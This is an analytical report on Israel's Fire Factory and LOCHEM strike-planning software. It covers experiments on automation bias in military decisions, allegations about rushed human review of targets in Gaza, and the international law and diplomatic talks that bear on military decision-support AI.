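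The 2026 study separated good advice from bad and compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed a wrong recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training.

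Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, nearly all the rounds expected.

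Other experiments have had differing results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or ally, and had to recall the mark on one of them. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it was fallible, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was initially 72.1 per cent but fell to 53.8 per cent in those cases, barely better than chance.

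*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment in Australia by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. They showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each and asked them whether to shoot the person approaching. Some clips carried AI-style labels, which were sometimes wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

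*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the study closest to the IDF. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Participants assessed intelligence on a target that came from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

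This is good evidence that Israeli soldiers don't simply defer to anything a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because it compares trust in machines with trust in human analysts, and a person can trust both too much. A higher approval rate after an explanation is an improvement only if the additional strikes approved are sound. One commenter on Schneier's blog also wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Still, the result gives Uri some support, because more information about the case removed the gap, and an army can provide that information without being able to explain every neuron.

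### From one target to a whole schedule

Participants in these experiments judged one case at a time, usually while looking at a picture, and in several experiments they gave their own answer before getting the machine's. None of them reviewed a strike schedule. An officer who does so has to judge many linked assignments and has no plan of their own to compare them with.

The contrast between the Australian and American results suggests that this matters. Cadets who could see the person on the screen ignored the labels, while people struggling to remember a fleeting image followed a robot's random advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, the people who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer. Reviewing a schedule is more like remembering the fleeting image, because nobody can tell by looking whether a 0.8 chance of success is right. Reviewers therefore probably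 defer to schedules more than the Israeli study suggests, although no one has measured this.

Reliable software may increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who see sensible schedules every day for a year may decide that checking them is a waste of time. The West Point experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice. It could not test whether they notice a problem, such as an outdated approval in a schedule, when the system gives no warning. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but the experiment did not establish that training caused the difference.

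A direct test of human review would be fairly simple. Researchers could give experienced planning officers schedules with deliberate faults, such as an oversized bomb or a strike timed for when a street is full, and vary the number of assignments and the time allowed. They would tell half the officers that a human staff had written the plan. The share of faults caught would be better evidence than any experiment so far of whether officers can properly check a plan in Fire Factory's "few more minutes".

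Shereshevsky worries less about deference than about the volume of attacks, an objection that would remain even if human review were perfect. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI that generates 50 a day. His argument is theoretical and concerns finding targets, but strike-planning software removes the next limit, the staff time needed to turn targets into raids. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy much less. Uri presented the added capacity as a benefit when he told Bloomberg that the same number of people could now "do much more".

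## Use in war since October 2023, and the rules that apply

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than three months after the Bloomberg report, and Israel began an air campaign in Gaza against thousands of targets. No public account identifies a raid in Gaza that Fire Factory planned, although the system, as officials had described it, would suit such a campaign well. Most writing about AI in that war concerns the tools that find targets.

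### Evidence of Fire Factory in Gaza

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, published in April 2024, war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott considered what would follow if the IDF had used Fire Factory in the war's first weeks. He relied on an article by Mimran and Dahan that described the system as a tool for targets the army had already authorised. He argued that if staff fed those targets straight into Fire Factory, they would have merged the work of intelligence officers, who decide what to attack, with that of operations officers, who decide how. In a later reply to a critic, he no longer treated the system's use as hypothetical, writing of the IDF "speeding up strikes with the assistance of Fire Factory", but he offered no new evidence.

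The critic, a former military lawyer named Cox, replied that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. The dispute depends on Mimran's description of Fire Factory as partly a target-development system. If it only schedules strikes on approved targets, it doesn't merge intelligence and operations work.

Other sources add little. In July 2024 Noah Sylvia wrote, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, that it was unknown whether the IDF used machine learning to plan strikes. A year later he wrote, without citing a source, that Fire Factory was first used in combat in 2021. Both statements could be true, since the system may not use machine learning, but his earlier caution makes the date harder to rely on. Early in the war, Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against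 Hamas* said it was too soon for AI to advise commanders on priority targets. That seems to conflict with the description of Fire Factory as a program that ranks targets, although the article was mostly about tools for ground forces.

Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes* gives the most detailed account of wartime strike planning, though it doesn't mention Fire Factory. It describes Nahalat Binyamin, an air force project of more than 100 people that plans attacks on high-value targets. Planners work out the angle of each bomb and the time between bombs to a tenth of a second. They also estimate how many people would die if the target turned out to be in a different room. One officer had up to ten teams preparing 20 targets for the next three hours. For these strikes, at least, people still did a great deal of the planning, using 3D models and other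 software.

The IDF probably used Fire Factory in Gaza. Officials said it was in use in July 2023, and nothing suggests the army withdrew it before October. It is unknown how many raids it planned or whether its plans were any good.

### How fast the strikes came

The air force hit 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 in the first 100, according to IDF figures cited by Elliott. Ben Daniel reports that by 10 November the army put the total at 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 860 targets a day in the first 100 hours and about 370 a day over the following month.

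The pace may have fallen because the air force was using up its target bank. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet after about 48 hours that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. RUSI adds that the IDF apparently carried out more "dynamic" strikes, on newly found targets, as it exhausted its stored ones. Fire Factory, which starts from approved targets, would have been most useful in those first days.

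Elliott doubts that lawyers could have properly reviewed 36 targets an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target. That is short, but some of the targets had probably passed a legal review before the war. Cox added that having a lawyer review every file is good practice when time allows, but that armies can't always manage it.

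### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations about human review concern two systems that help find targets. According to Sylvia, Gospel helps create target profiles for buildings, and Lavender helps create them for people. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) alleged that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, with little human oversight. Elliott writes that intelligence sources put the number at 37,000 and said analysts spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before approving it.

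The IDF replied that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second claim. He suggests that the IDF was describing how staff should use the tools, while the sources were describing how staff actually used them, so both accounts could be largely accurate.

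The argument resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Ben Kimon (2026), in *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, reports that security officials acknowledged using algorithms to flag targets but said at least two people check each one. An intelligence officer approves the target, then a commander in the operations branch approves the attack. A senior officer also rejected an interviewee's claim that the army had once approved a strike expected to kill 500 people. He said the army had permitted no more than a few tens of civilian deaths. This conflicts with the +972 reporting, which, according to RUSI's summary, put the limit at over 100 when the target was a senior commander.

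The officials did not say how long either of the two approvals takes. Sylvia grew more doubtful about the checks as the war went on. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, his earlier article for RUSI, he wrote that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. By July 2024 he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, and suspected that legal advice might be a formality if the predicted deaths fell below a fixed limit.

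### Why these findings don't transfer directly to strike planning

The 20-second claim is about an analyst confirming that a man belongs to Hamas. An officer reviewing a raid plan has different information and looks for different mistakes, such as an oversized bomb or a badly timed attack. RUSI also relays the claim that the IDF tolerated a 10 per cent misidentification rate in Lavender. That figure doesn't indicate how often Fire Factory recommends the wrong munition load, and nobody has published an error rate for Fire Factory.

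Errors in target generation still pass into the plan. Suppose intelligence staff approve 100 targets a day, planners can prepare attacks on 40, and there are enough aircraft to attack 60. Software that doubles the planners' capacity raises the number of strikes from 40 to 60, the most the aircraft can carry out. If one approved target in ten is a mistake, mistaken strikes rise from four a day to six, even though the planning software has made no errors.

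If the staff approve only 30 targets a day, the same software adds no strikes. The cabinet exchange suggests that approved targets were the limit in Gaza two days into the war. Planning speed would have mattered more on some later days. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF sometimes found 400 new targets in a day and hit half of them that same day, which requires planning 200 attacks within hours. He did not name the planning system.

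Faster planning can also reduce harm. RUSI points out that a good tool could show an officer how different bombs and attack times would be likely to affect civilians, and so lead to a smaller bomb or a cancelled strike. The result depends on the limits that commanders set, because an optimiser with a cap would apply a high limit as reliably as a low one. An air force colonel told Ynetnews that the service had revised its collateral-damage thresholds more than 100 times during the war. Mimran, quoted in the NZ Herald, said the IDF had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014. The paper reported that in the Gaza war the figure rose to about 15 for a low-level militant.

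### LOCHEM and the 2026 war with Iran

Much more is public about strike planning in Israel's two wars with Iran. The first, Operation Rising Lion, lasted 12 days in June 2025. The second, Operation Roaring Lion, lasted from late February 2026 until a ceasefire in April. Its opening wave involved 200 attack aircraft and dozens of refuelling planes operating 1,800 to 2,000 km from Israel, according to Kalisky's *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026).

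The LOCHEM system handled all the planning for attacks on Iran, according to Col. Rotem Beshi, whose Matzpen unit manages it. He told The Jerusalem Post that his unit's tools helped set priorities and plan whole waves of attacks. He said that collecting some of the data for operational decisions used to take days and now took hours, or in some cases minutes. When the Post asked how LOCHEM had affected the ranking of about 4,800 Iranian targets, Beshi declined to give specifics.

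According to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, which spells the names "Loham" and "Bashi", LOCHEM links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, and a plan made in it becomes a mission that reaches the pilot. A separate program, Gantt-IT, manages timelines so that, for example, aircraft don't bomb a place while Israeli troops are there.

| | Fire Factory | LOCHEM |
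|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Approved targets | The target bank |
| Weapons | Calculates munition loads | Matches targets with available munitions |
| Priorities | Ranks targets | Helped set priorities, with other Matzpen tools |
| Aircraft | Assigns targets to aircraft and drones | Links targets to aircraft and their fuel |
| Timing | Proposes a schedule | Plans waves of attacks |
| Known to be in use | By July 2023 | From June 2025 |

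Fire Factory and LOCHEM do much the same work, and they may come from the same part of the army. Col. Uri, who described Fire Factory in 2023, led the digital transformation unit, which The Jerusalem Post places in the communications and cyber directorate. Matzpen is also part of that directorate. But Beshi said LOCHEM first became operational in June 2025 "after years of development", so it can't simply be Fire Factory under a new name. Any other connection between them is unknown.

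Target generation for Iran was a separate job. In March 2026 Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reported that hundreds of intelligence staff had worked in teams on particular kinds of target, such as commanders or missile stocks, and that the list of targets had grown by hundreds of per cent in less than a year. Beshi also told the Post that intelligence first finds a target, and that operational processes, detailed planning, approval and the attack follow in that order. In his account, therefore, someone approves the plan after the software has helped to make it, as officials said of Fire Factory.

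Reports of the campaign's scale differ widely. Ynetnews reported more than 15,000 targets in 15 days. The IDF counted about 4,000 targets in the whole campaign, with 10,800 strike points and more than 18,000 bombs, according to i24NEWS in *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit*. Ynetnews may have confused targets with munitions, since Israel National News reported in March that the air force had dropped more than 15,000 munitions on Iran. Its figure may also include American strikes.

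According to IDF figures, the air force hit roughly 100 targets a day in Iran, far fewer than in Gaza in 2023. Iran is much further away, and each attack needed more fuel and coordination. Strike counts therefore can't show what a planning tool contributed unless the other limits on the air force are also known.

### The AI division and AI agents

In December 2025, between the two wars, the IDF announced an AI division called Bina. The head of the directorate said the aim was "to turn one tank into a hundred tanks". Bina took over responsibilities from Matzpen and several other technology units, according to CTech's *IDF unveils new AI command as Israel prepares for the next decade*.

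During the 2026 war, a senior military official said that AI was helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. According to Ynetnews' *Shaping the new battlefield*, he added that the IDF had begun using AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks independently alongside human operators, in some undisclosed systems. He did not say that agents were planning strikes.

CTech's *From drones to warnings*, probably based on the same briefing, reports that mission-planning tools were coordinating hundreds of operations at once and doing work that would otherwise have needed large teams. The official insisted that the IDF does not let AI make life-and-death decisions autonomously. Both statements can be true, but without those teams, fewer people look at each strike before the final approval.

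### Was the software unregulated?

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that no international or state-level regulation covered such systems. This was true of rules written specifically for military AI, but readers could wrongly conclude that no law applied.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever software the attacker used to plan it. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Mimran notes that these precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is neither civilian nor a civilian object. The commander still has that duty if Fire Factory schedules a strike on a building approved as a target four months earlier. These core rules bind Israel as customary law even where it has not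 joined the treaty that sets them out.

The rule in that treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, most relevant to new technology is Article 36. It requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare when they develop, acquire or adopt it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the treaty. According to Mimran, the United States conducts such reviews anyway and Israel does not.

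In his *JUSTICE* article, Mimran argues that Fire Factory and Gospel "invite review as means of warfare" because they facilitate military action and guide operational decisions. He wants lawyers and technical experts to examine whether people can understand how a system works and whether its design or data are biased. He accepts that a review might conclude that AI helps commanders follow the law.

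Mimran's test is too broad, because maps and weather forecasts also guide operational decisions. A stronger reason to review Fire Factory is that the munition loads and strike times it recommends affect how many civilians are likely to die. This holds even if Mimran is wrong that the system proposes targets. Reviewers could check whether its score includes civilian harm, whether it flags old approvals, and what it does when no plan satisfies every limit.

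A single review before adoption would not be enough, because the software and its settings keep changing. Beshi said LOCHEM had evolved between the two Iran wars, and the air force's collateral thresholds changed on average several times a month. Israel accepted much of this in principle in its 2025 submission to the United Nations, where it listed legal reviews among the steps states should take, along with safeguards "throughout the life cycle" of military AI. Israel did not say there whether it had reviewed any particular system.

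### The declarations Israel has joined

Governments have agreed on several statements about military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding. Ynetnews reported that over 60 countries signed the first, the Call to Action from a February 2023 summit in The Hague, but Israel declined to endorse it.

At the same summit, the United States unveiled its own Political Declaration. The first 32 states endorsed it that November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Israel was not on the early list in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, but it said in its 2025 submission that it had recently joined. Israel also voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024. At another summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries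 attending backed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Israel's position on the new declaration is unclear.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the text most relevant to Fire Factory. According to a Pentagon account in Defense and Munitions, military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. The declaration, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a responsible human chain of command. Israel has therefore made a political commitment that covers strike-planning software, but nobody can enforce it in court.

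The Israeli government's December 2023 AI guidelines are voluntary and, according to Mimran, advise regulators on the use of AI in their respective fields. Bloomberg's statement therefore remains accurate about binding rules specific to military AI.

### The Geneva talks

That could change slowly. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Every decision needs consensus, and while most states came to the meeting in favour of a legally binding agreement, the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept one.

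*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the final night. Under a draft from about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had disappeared. The countries left open whether the result will be binding.

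Fire Factory would probably fall outside it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives a similar definition. The officials say that people choose Fire Factory's targets and approve its plans, and that the software doesn't fire anything. Campaigners usually make this distinction too. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) treats Israel's use of AI in Gaza as part of "military AI more broadly", separate from autonomous weapons.

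The boundary could still move. After the Geneva decision, the group's director spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", which could cover planning software. The drafters will also have to decide what counts as human intervention. If planning software sent missions straight to drones and an officer approved a thousand of them with one click, some governments would call the whole system an autonomous weapon, while others would argue that the click counts as human intervention.
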